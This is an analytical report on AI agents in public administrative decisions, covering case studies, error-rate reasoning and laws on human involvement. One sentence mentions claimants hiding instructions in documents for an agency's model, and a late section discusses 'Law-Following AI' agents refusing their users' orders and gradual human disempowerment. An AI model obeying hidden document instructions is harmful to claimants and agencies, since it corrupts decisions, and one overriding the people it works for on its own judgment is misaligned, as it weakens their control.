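The agent now has to find the right rule. If arrears count in the month when the employer pays them, she earned €1,850 in March and gets nothing for that month. If they count in the months when she did the work, she earned €1,650 in January, €1,650 in February and €1,450 in March, so she qualifies for all three. The agent can search the regulations, draft a decision that cites the rule and both payslips, and pass it to an official. If the regulations don't cover arrears, it should pass on the open question and the relevant documents instead of drafting a confident answer.

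An official could check the figures against the payslips in a minute, but would need much longer to discover that the agent had found the general rule on arrears and missed an exception to it.

Whether the agent is only assisting also depends on what happens before the draft. If it asks the woman for a bank statement within 14 days, and the system closes her claim when she doesn't reply, she gets no money even though no official has refused her. Requests for documents look like harmless paperwork, so an agency could easily hand them to an agent without noticing that it had also handed over some of the refusals.

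### Disability: checking the draft

The SSA had strong reasons to want help. Most people who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year for an answer, and nearly 110,000 died before they got one. Wide differences between judges, which researchers had first documented in the 1970s, also persisted.

Its best-known tool, Insight, reads written decisions and flags roughly 30 kinds of possible mistake for staff. For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records. Staff who handle appeals have used it since late 2017, and staff who draft decisions after hearings since late 2018. Insight doesn't decide any part of a claim or recommend a remedy, and users see an on-screen reminder to treat the flags as a starting point.

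Insight depends heavily on earlier standardisation. Disability decisions follow the same five steps in the same order, and staff write them from a template, so the software can find each conclusion in roughly the same place. The agency had also spent years clarifying its policies, which made staff more likely to agree with the warnings.

Glaze and colleagues report that internal SSA studies associate Insight with better work and faster processing, but they concede that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. It is therefore hard to say how many claimants got a correct decision because of it.

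A less successful model from the same agency estimated each claimant's chance of an award from data about the case. Staff took the claims with the highest estimates first, but the agency did not show the estimates to the people deciding the claims. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, while only 2.5% to 3% of cases normally ended in a full award. Even if it had found every one of those, at least 70% of its picks would have been wrong. These errors did little harm because the model only changed the order of the queue, but if the SSA had used it to grant benefits, most of the awards would have been mistakes.

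Newer tools analyse the medical evidence itself. IMAGEN turns clinical text from health records into data that help examiners find the relevant passages, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. The federal Technology Modernization Fund has put just under $2 million into IMAGEN and the SSA's case-processing system since October 2024. The fund's page, *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, lists more accurate decisions and thousands of saved working hours among the expected benefits, but gives no measured results.

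### Asylum: summarising the interview

British asylum officials may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools that the department tested between May and December 2024. One uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in each country and summarises what it finds.

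| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes amount to 32% of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript. The participants logged their own cases, and the department chose offices that were available, so the savings in ordinary use could be quite different.

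There is less evidence on accuracy. Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested only summaries that had passed a human check. If the same tool produced 10,000 summaries without that check, about 900 faulty ones would reach officials. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government addressed error rates by describing this check.

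Even after the specialists had removed the faulty summaries, 23% of the officials surveyed (about six of only 26) were not fully confident in the rest, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. One complaint was that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, but without them an official has to search the transcript to check a doubtful sentence.

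The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions met its standard. It concluded that the tools made decisions neither better nor worse, which seems too confident. If reviewers had looked at 50 decisions from each group and 90% had passed, a difference of about 12 percentage points either way could have been due to chance. The evaluation also doesn't separate difficult claims from the rest, though these are where a missing detail is most likely to change the outcome.

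*Asylum*, a written answer by a Home Office minister, says the summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026 (Norris, 2026). Officials must still read all the evidence before they decide. That rule is reassuring, but it is in tension with the promised savings. The tool can legitimately save time by reminding an official of a transcript they read weeks ago. It can also save time because the official reads the transcript less carefully, and a time log would not show which had happened.

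Critics also question whether a summary is just an aid. A legal opinion covered by EIN, a British immigration-law service, argues that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than merely organise the sources. That seems right, since an official who reads the summary first will read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind. None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision, but people are poor judges of what influences them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), from the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, calls for evaluations that the government publishes and outsiders review.

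### Child welfare: when the plan goes out of date

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* compares a language model with human readers on cases of different lengths. The study was a collaboration with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. Caseworkers there write a plan for each family, with goals such as treatment for addiction, and then record every visit and phone call in notes.

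The team took 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of lengths. They asked the model to summarise each note and then say whether it showed progress or work towards a goal in the plan. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and answered the same question, and asked two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Same answer as the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
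|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was clearly lower in the two longer groups, mainly because the model more often detected progress where the researcher saw none.

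Some errors were fairly simple. The model missed a note about a mother in hospital because it didn't connect the hospital's acronym, or the mental-health term "Form 1", with her treatment goal. It also credited a parent with things somebody else had done, because the researchers had removed names to protect the families.

Other errors occurred when a family's circumstances changed. A plan might ask a father to improve contact with his child, and then a court might put him under house arrest. The caseworker would turn to the new problem, and the notes would relate less and less to the plan. In long cases this happened repeatedly, and new plans helped only for a while.

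Sometimes people couldn't agree on the right answer either. One plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the visits personally. A manager might not count that as progress towards mediation, because mediating isn't the caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do such things to win a family's trust.

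The error rates are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform. The team used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, because it could run on local computers without sending private files elsewhere. A stronger model would probably recognise the acronym and might notice that a plan was out of date, but someone would still have to decide the family's new goal.

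The study also tested how well a model reads notes, which is easier than deciding what should happen to a child. The Los Angeles experiment with default judgments came closer to measuring decisions, and the AI assistant made law students more accurate. But the students were working through a checklist of legal requirements, whereas an asylum official has to judge whether an applicant's story is true.

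### Why half right is not enough

Researchers often measure AI agents by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, which is a sensible way to track progress. That rate can already be useful in programming, because a programmer can run the code and ask for another attempt if it fails. A benefits decision can't be tested this way, because a wrong refusal is hard to distinguish from a correct one.

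Suppose an agent decides half of 10,000 hard cases correctly. If it can reliably identify which half, it can finish those 5,000 and pass the rest to officials. Otherwise, officials have to check all 10,000. An agent that finishes only 20% of cases but is almost never wrong about those could therefore be more useful than one that finishes every case and is right 80% of the time.

Long cases are difficult partly because small risks add up. The claim with two payslips takes about eight steps, from reading the first payslip to applying the rule on arrears. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole case right only about 85% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole case, it would need about 99.9% at each step. Real agents may do better because they sometimes catch their own mistakes, but a misread figure can pass through every later step without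 causing a visible error.

How accurate an agent must be depends on how much harm its errors do. In the earlier cost example, a hard case took €120 of an official's time. Even an agent that costs nothing to run would therefore save only €12,000 per 100 cases, so it isn't worth using if it makes more than six additional errors that each do €2,000 of harm. If a wrong refusal does €10,000 of harm, the limit is 1.2 per 100.

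An agency also needs evidence that the agent meets the limit, and for rare cases there may never be enough. If a kind of exception occurs ten times a year and the agent gets all ten right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the agency would need about 300 cases without a mistake, which would take 30 years, and the law would have changed long before then. Good results on common cases make success on rare ones more plausible, but the child-welfare figures are a reason not to assume it.

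### The same mistake in every file

Two systems with the same error rate can do different kinds of harm. Suppose 100 officials decide 10,000 claims and make scattered mistakes in 2% of them, so 200 people get a wrong decision. Now suppose one model decides all the claims, and its only mistake is to get every claim involving arrears wrong. If 2% of the claims involve arrears, 200 people still get a wrong decision, but they are now all the claimants with arrears.

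The model's mistake may be harder to recognise, because officials who disagree about arrears will eventually notice, while a model that treats everyone the same way seems to be applying a policy. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh warn that an AI agent's error can reach thousands of people before anyone notices. They add that each step an agent takes builds on the last, so the cause may be impossible to trace by the time the harm appears. Good records of each step would help people trace the cause, but wouldn't stop an error from spreading before it is noticed.

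A second AI system can check the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, compared with nearly 10% if they misread the same rule in the same way.

Applicants will adapt to these systems too. If advisers learn that claims containing the phrase "unable to stand for more than ten minutes" tend to succeed, honest claimants will use it, but so will people it doesn't describe. Over time, the phrase will stop helping to distinguish strong claims from weak ones. Someone might also hide instructions in a document, hoping the agency's model will follow them. The agency can keep its methods secret to make this harder, but then honest applicants can't find out what evidence they need.

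The evidence itself may also come from an AI system. The SSA sponsored the National Academies workshop in April 2026 partly to find out how AI affects the medical records it receives, and how it might recognise these effects. If a doctor's software wrongly records that a patient "walks without difficulty", the agency's software may extract the error unchanged. The examiner then has two outputs that seem to confirm each other, although only the doctor's software had any contact with the patient.

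### Learning from yesterday's exceptions

Each exception an official settles gives the agency a case file and a matching decision. A model trained on thousands of these pairs can produce decisions that resemble the officials'. The SSA built parts of Insight this way from past hearing decisions, with legally trained staff labelling the examples.

Training a model only on past outcomes would have been risky. Judges differed, and the SSA also found that its staff used shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable decision but occasionally to a wrong one. The model would have learned those shortcuts too.

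The agency also learned from decisions that had gone wrong. It recorded why its appeals body and the federal courts sent cases back, charted the reasons by office and by court, and used the results to train staff and clarify policies. A case sent back is more useful for learning than an ordinary decision because it comes with a reason, but it exists only if somebody appealed.

New kinds of case cause a deeper problem, because past decisions may be wrong for them. For example, the Dutch family supplement stopped relying on the registers for parents who flee to an emergency shelter. A model trained on earlier decisions would presumably have kept using the registers, and training it on more old cases would only have made it more confident.

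Language models have an advantage when rules change, because an agency can give them the text of a new rule on the day it takes effect instead of waiting for hundreds of examples. The Home Office's search tool similarly gives officials the current country notes. But a new rule usually leaves some questions open, such as how long a stay in a shelter must last, and officials and courts settle these over the first months. A model used before then may rely on older cases that only look similar.

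AI drafts can also add errors to the records that later models learn from. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and officials correct 40. The archive then holds 60 mistakes with an official's signature, and the next model will learn from them as if they were correct. An agency can limit the damage by saving each draft with the final decision and the reason for any change, and by having officials decide some cases without seeing a draft. Caseworkers sometimes add to the problem by changing what they enter to get around a tool's bad recommendations, as earlier child-welfare research found.

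An agency that automates exceptions by learning from its staff's decisions gets no new human decisions on the kinds of cases people stop handling. This limits how far it can automate this way.

### Officials who want to drop the human step

In May 2026 Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, saw no option but to take people out of the loop if AI agents take over low-risk tasks, such as requesting documents from a company. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. He was discussing agents for the office that oversees truck and bus safety, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year for around 7 million drivers and believes it misses many fraudulent companies.

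The department was only considering this. Saini also said government must be able to explain its decisions, and he suggested starting with "benign" ones.

Officials at the same conference disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said the department would never remove people from the process. Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare, said its work was too complex for AI to replace staff. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because an agency can stop requiring an official's approval at a few steps without replacing the official.

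Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because budget cuts had left too few people, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He was talking about IT tools, not decisions on food stamps or farm payments. He also wanted AI agents to have minimal access and to run alone only on well-protected networks with continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection defended keeping people in the loop, comparing the alternative to giving a child a gun. Kevin Walsh, of Congress's audit office, doubted that the government had enough oversight or understanding of what the technology was doing.

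Saini and Rojas both argue from a shortage of staff. The shortage is a good reason not to have people approve every action, and the earlier figures on rushed reviews support this, but it doesn't show that the AI is accurate enough to work without reviewers. A department that can't afford reviewers may also struggle to afford people to monitor the agents, investigate complaints and repair any damage.

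### The Emirates' two-year plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates government announced that half of its sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, including "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Ministries are to introduce it in phases, with continuous assessment of the results. The government will also judge ministers and senior officials on how quickly they adopt it.

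The first four agents followed on 20 May, for tasks from tax audits to customer support (Khaleej Times, *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*, 2026). The 50% is still a target, and the announcement doesn't define when a service counts as converted. An agent that answers questions about parking permits and one that refuses residence permits could both count, so even at 50% we wouldn't know how many decisions people had stopped making.

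Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They describe two hypothetical cases, a migrant worker who loses his right to stay because the system can't read his employer's filings, and a mother whose appeal takes her from one automated system to another. The Emirates could avoid both outcomes by sending unclear files and all appeals to people.

Their criticism of the incentives is harder to answer. Ministers who must show quick progress will probably convert the simplest services first, which should do little harm. Once those run out, the quickest way to convert the rest is to let the agents send fewer cases to people.

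## Laws and arguments for keeping a person in the decision

Ministers can hand cases to software only as far as the law allows. Some laws reserve certain decisions for officials. Others let software decide but give people a way to reach an official before or after the decision takes effect. Several governments have recently changed these rules, mostly to allow more automation.

### Discretion stays with German officials

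Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has let an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation). Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes, such as closing a restaurant after a hygiene breach or only warning the owner. They have a margin of appreciation when they apply a vague term and the courts will review their reading only in part.

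In Germany, software may register a car, because an owner who meets the conditions is entitled to the registration. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's survey of the country's law on automated decisions, *Germany* (2026), lists this and the broadcasting fee notice among the few practical examples so far. There are so few partly because the legislature has to approve each use and can't leave the choice to the agencies.

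Whether officials have discretion is a poor guide to how hard a decision is. German courts can fully review whether a project serves a "prevailing public interest", so officials have no discretion over that question, yet an ordinary program cannot weigh the interests. Conversely, an agency may formally have discretion when the facts leave only one lawful outcome, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think that automation may then be lawful.

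Germany's tax and social-benefit laws avoid the problem because their test doesn't mention discretion. The test is whether there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Bavaria's general law of 2022 also drops the ban on discretion. Agencies there must regularly check their algorithms for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness" and offer advice and hearings that don't require a computer.

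Section 35a is also easy to avoid, because it covers only full automation, and German law places few limits on software that only recommends a decision. The Dutch grants officials of the 1980s, who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, would have been involved enough to keep their decisions outside the section. An agency that breaks the rule may also face few consequences. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, an automatic decision without the required legal basis is unlawful but not usually void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. A court is more likely to overturn a decision that called for discretion, because the lack of an official's judgement is then a defect of substance too.

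### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not an official would have had discretion. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions the person has explicitly consented to, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies rely mostly on the last exception, which allows a parliament to let software refuse a benefit if the law includes those safeguards.

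The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted the article broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept secret how it weighted the factors and argued that its customers made the decisions.

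The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have got an explanation, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company or agency has to comply even if nobody complains. National laws that permit automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

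The judgment concerned a private company, but its reasoning could also apply to a benefits office whose staff stop payments whenever a fraud score is high. If so, an agency could not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the decision.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite one commentator who objects that the court replaced the clear test of whether a person took part in the decision with the uncertain test of how much the machine influenced that person. The objection has some force, because the rate at which reviewers follow a tool doesn't show whether they check its output, and the person affected by the decision is unlikely to have better evidence.

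### A hearing before the money stops

American law starts with what the person is about to lose. New York City used to stop welfare payments first and hold a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. The city had to explain its reasons and let recipients speak, present evidence and confront hostile witnesses. Someone who had taken no part in the original decision then had to rule on the case.

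The court considered written objections unrealistic for most recipients, many of whom could not write well enough to make their case. It required a hearing to be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". An agency that accepts objections only through an online form would have trouble meeting that standard.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* allows agencies to use software to grant welfare, compare records and propose stopping a payment. But if the recipient asks for a hearing, the agency must keep paying until a person has held one.

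Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court declined to extend this to disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The court reasoned that disability recipients were less likely to be destitute and that their cases depended largely on medical reports, so an oral hearing beforehand would add less. This test resembles the cost condition for automating exceptions, except that it includes the harm to the person from the start.

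### Duties that depend on impact

Canada requires a person to make the decision only when the stakes are high. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, has federal agencies use a questionnaire to rate each system's impact from level I (little) to level IV (very high). Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV "the final decision must be made by a human".

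The visitor-visa system is rated level II (moderate), so the directive would let software make the final decision. An officer makes it now for reasons other than the directive. Much depends on the rating, which comes from a questionnaire the department fills in itself.

Canada has also published a register of its AI systems, which could help outsiders check such ratings. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe the technology at length but reveal little about how officials use their judgement alongside it. That is a serious gap when a legal duty depends on who makes the final decision.

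In April 2025 the US government merged two older categories of system into one, "high impact". It covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, and train the staff who use them. Software may still make the first decision, and agencies have to give people harmed by it timely human review and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate".

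Agencies apply the category very differently. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compares their lists for 2025:

| Department | Share of AI uses rated high impact |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |

HHS also runs a tool that extracts information about the parents of children separated from them at the border. The tool counted as safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 the department decided it was not high impact, because it only pulls data from scanned notices and isn't a principal basis for any decision. That may be correct, but an official who relies on the extracted data could miss a detail in the original notice. In SCHUFA, the court reached the opposite conclusion about a preparatory step because of how much weight people gave it.

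The EU's AI Act classes most systems that public agencies use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. These requirements make supervision possible but don't require anyone to approve each decision. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027.

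### The limits move

Finnish agencies had been automating decisions for years before parliament settled whether they could. In 2019 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automatic decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Legislation in force since May 2023 provides one. An agency may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, which excludes models that learn their own. An official must handle any request for a correction.

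The Finnish law lets software decide routine cases but not objections. Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions by itself, but they must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so disability benefits are harder to automate than parking permits. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who merely signs off should not count as involvement.

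In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that Article 22 list the cases in which automatic decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right to avoid them. Little would change for public agencies, which could still rely on national laws that include safeguards.

Austria is making a larger change. Existing procedure law requires a person to approve each decision, according to explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament. The lower house has now voted to let agencies issue written first-instance decisions, including fines, without anyone looking at them. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* described the upper house's approval at the time as a formality. It also reports that the new law covers cases that involve discretion, although the government presented the reform as a measure for simple, standardised cases, according to Kurier's *Digitale Verwaltung*.

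Austria's safeguard is an unusually strong right to object. Anyone who receives an automatic decision can void it from the beginning by objecting within two weeks, with or without reasons. As with German payment orders, this does not help someone who never opens the letter.

Germany may soon stop requiring a special law for each use of automation by federal agencies. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* describes an interior ministry draft that would let each agency decide for itself whether to automate, including with AI. An official would still have to handle complex balancing decisions, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and cases where the applicant gives good reasons for a closer look. The ministry expects the whole bill, which would also speed up business permits, to save the administration €226 million a year at first.

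The draft does not specify who would identify a case as complex. If the software does the sorting, the legal limit depends on how accurate the triage is, and triage is least accurate on cases unlike earlier ones. An applicant who wants an official to handle the case must also give reasons, which an objector in Austria does not have to do.

Ministers had planned to adopt the draft on 2 December 2026. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte* (2026) does not list it among that day's decisions, and the financial news article *Bürokratieabbau* reported that it was expected in cabinet the following week. Parliament would then have to pass it.

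Australia has slowly moved towards more control of automated decisions since Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for them, and the government began consulting the public on one in late 2024. A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when agencies and companies must explain in their privacy policies which significant decisions their software makes or substantially supports. This change does not give people a right to have a human make the decision.

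### Mercy and unforeseen cases

Suppose a benefits office refuses any claim that arrives after the deadline, and a man files late because his wife died that week. If the rules include a hardship clause, an official can accept his claim. The legislature could add an exception for bereavement, but the next late claim may come from someone whose house has flooded, and no list of exceptions will ever be complete.

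German procedure law requires an agency that decides automatically to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic process would not have found. So the man needs a place to write about his wife's death, and someone at the agency has to read it.

Showing mercy doesn't require an official in every case. If 1,000 people file late and 30 have a reason that deserves mercy, an official who sees 1,000 identical forms can't tell which 30 they are, so the reasons have to reach the agency first. A language model could read all the explanations and pass on to an official any that mention an illness, a death or a disaster. As long as it can't reject cases, its mistakes would leave people no worse off than an automatic refusal would.

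Showing mercy only when people request it favours those who know how to ask. The man may be too distressed to fill in another form, and the 1,000 might include ten more like him who write nothing. An agency could reach some of them by phoning people before refusing them, which is a better use of an official's time than countersigning refusals.

### Someone who answers for the decision

In a democracy, officials answer to ministers, and ministers answer to voters or their representatives. Schmitz and Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that this chain works only if everyone in it responds to rewards and penalties. An official who breaks the rules may lose a promotion or a job, but software cannot be penalized in this way.

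They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between the people and the system. They argue that institutions create ethics sinks through poor design, for example by buying a system that keeps no usable records, and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. They want institutions to keep a clear line of human responsibility and make sure staff can verify that the system works properly.

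Under Austria's reform, an automatic decision will no longer carry the name of a responsible person. According to Heute, Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, complained that the law doesn't settle who is responsible for errors.

Putting an official's name on every letter would be a weak way to ensure accountability. If an official signs 100 automatic refusals a day and one is wrong because a programmer misread the statute, punishing the official would be unfair and wouldn't correct the program. It makes more sense to hold a named manager responsible for the whole workflow, with the power to suspend it and a duty to publish its error rate. An individual case also needs a responsible person once somebody challenges it.

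Robodebt is a reason to be cautious about even that. The officials behind it could be identified, but the corruption findings against two of them came years after the damage.

### Officials who refuse

In 1972 the Nixon White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of political opponents to investigate. He took it to the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. In a tax office where a risk-management system selects returns to audit, someone could carry out a similar order by adding a few lines to a configuration file.

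*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader argument from this kind of dependence. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of that work, a government loses a reason to listen to its citizens and loses the staff who could delay or refuse orders. This can happen without any machine rebelling, since each replacement may look sensible by itself.

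Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that automation may make an agency less able to resist extreme policies. Officials differ in their moral outlook, so some will question an instruction that others accept. Replacing many of them with one technology reduces that variety.

The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report it. Suppose each person who has to carry out the order has an independent 1% chance of doing so. If the order needs 1,000 officials, the chance that at least one will refuse or report it is above 99.99%. If ten programmers can carry it out, the chance is just under 10%.

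The calculation assumes that officials decide independently, but they rarely do, because they share superiors, pressures and fears. A single refusal also may not stop a program. Robodebt ran for years even though some officials knew about its legal problems and tribunal members kept ruling against it.

One objection to the argument about states is that pensioners supply little labour, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* can answer that elections depend on people who count the votes and enforce court rulings, and that the danger begins when machines do those jobs too. That seems right, but the argument is then more about armies, courts and police forces than about child benefit.

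An official who can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful reform that voters chose. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge a trade-off between carrying out legislation quickly and preserving the rigidity that keeps a state stable.

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. Such agents might refuse illegal orders more reliably than officials who fear for their jobs. Whether they would protect anyone depends on who can alter or replace them. A government that wants to break the law could order a different model from another supplier, which would be easier than replacing 1,000 officials.

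These arguments don't require a person in every decision. A clerk who approves one tax audit at a time might never notice that the names on the files come from a list of political opponents. People who see the selection rules and the overall results are best placed to notice, so an agency needs enough of them, from more than one department, with legal protection if they speak up.

### How far officials disagree

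The strongest argument against leaving decisions to people is that they can decide similar cases very differently. In *Refugee Roulette*, a study of American asylum decisions, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The two judges' applicants may have differed somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap.

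In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge published *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, an experiment in which 50 federal judges proposed sentences based on the same files. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

Disability decisions also vary by examiner, although the Supreme Court had expected them to rest on fairly objective medical reports. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used differences in examiners' strictness to estimate that the choice of examiner could change the outcome for about 23% of applicants.

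Software would treat all these people alike, though not necessarily correctly. A model trained on the stricter Miami judge's decisions would consistently refuse about 95% of Colombians. If one model replaced the two judges, the outcome would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but the model could apply either judge's standard.

Agencies can also reduce inconsistency without handing the decision to software. If three officials each have an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Reviewing every case three times costs three times as much, so an agency might reserve the extra reviews for cases where the first official and the software disagree, though this would miss cases where both make the same error.

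Bias is harder to remove this way, because colleagues may share it. Software that advises officials may narrow a racial gap, as the risk score in the Colorado child protection trial seems to have done, or widen it, as Kentucky's bail tool did. Officials made the final decision in both places, so the effect on fairness depended on how they used the tool.

Officials may also take bribes. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) followed 822 people in Delhi who wanted a driving licence. Most of those who got one had not taken the driving test, usually because they had paid an agent who knew how to deal with the office. A program that issues licences can't take bribes, but if an official still enters the test result, applicants can bribe that official, and the program will issue licences to people who can't drive.

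Delay may do more harm than all of these. Unless the government also hired more staff, a rule requiring a person in every case would lengthen queues like the one for American disability appeals, in which many people died waiting. Applicants who could have been approved automatically would also wait longer. Two of the arguments for involving a person, mercy and protection from unforeseen harm, don't apply to someone who is getting what they asked for. Canada's visa software and Austria's family allowance both reflect this by approving applications automatically but not refusing them.

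### When an appeal comes too late

The case for involving a person before a decision is made depends mostly on whether an objection afterwards can put things right. If someone wrongly gets a €76 traffic fine and has it cancelled a month later, he has lost some time, and a right to object is enough. But no appeal can restore what someone loses when a state wrongly deports him to a country where he faces torture.

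Suppose an official can check each refusal for €40, 1% of refusals are wrong, and the official catches nine in ten of those. Checking 1,000 refusals costs €40,000 and prevents nine wrong ones, or about €4,400 for each one prevented. The check is worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than €4,400 of harm that a later objection wouldn't repair.

A traffic fine falls far below that line. Losing a month's benefit may fall on either side, depending on whether the family has savings or will miss the rent. Asylum refusals, deportations and the removal of children are well above it, so under this argument a person must be involved in every case.

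Legislatures can reduce the irreparable harm from wrong decisions instead of paying officials to check every decision. If benefits continue until the hearing, as *Goldberg* requires, a family that objects doesn't miss the rent. Austria's rule that an objection voids the decision works in the same way, but both rules protect only those who object. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a family €6,000 if it stands and nothing if the family objects. If half of the families object, the average irreparable harm is €3,000, and the check isn't worth its cost. If only one in ten objects, the average is €5,400, and the agency should have an official check every refusal.

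The calculation also depends on the official catching nine in ten errors, which takes time and evidence. An official who spent four minutes on each file, as Los Angeles court staff do on default judgments, might catch one in ten. Each check would then cost less, perhaps €4, but the threshold would stay almost the same, at about €4,000, and the check would not help nine in ten of the people wrongly refused. In a deportation case, such a check would satisfy a law requiring a human decision but leave most of the harm in place.
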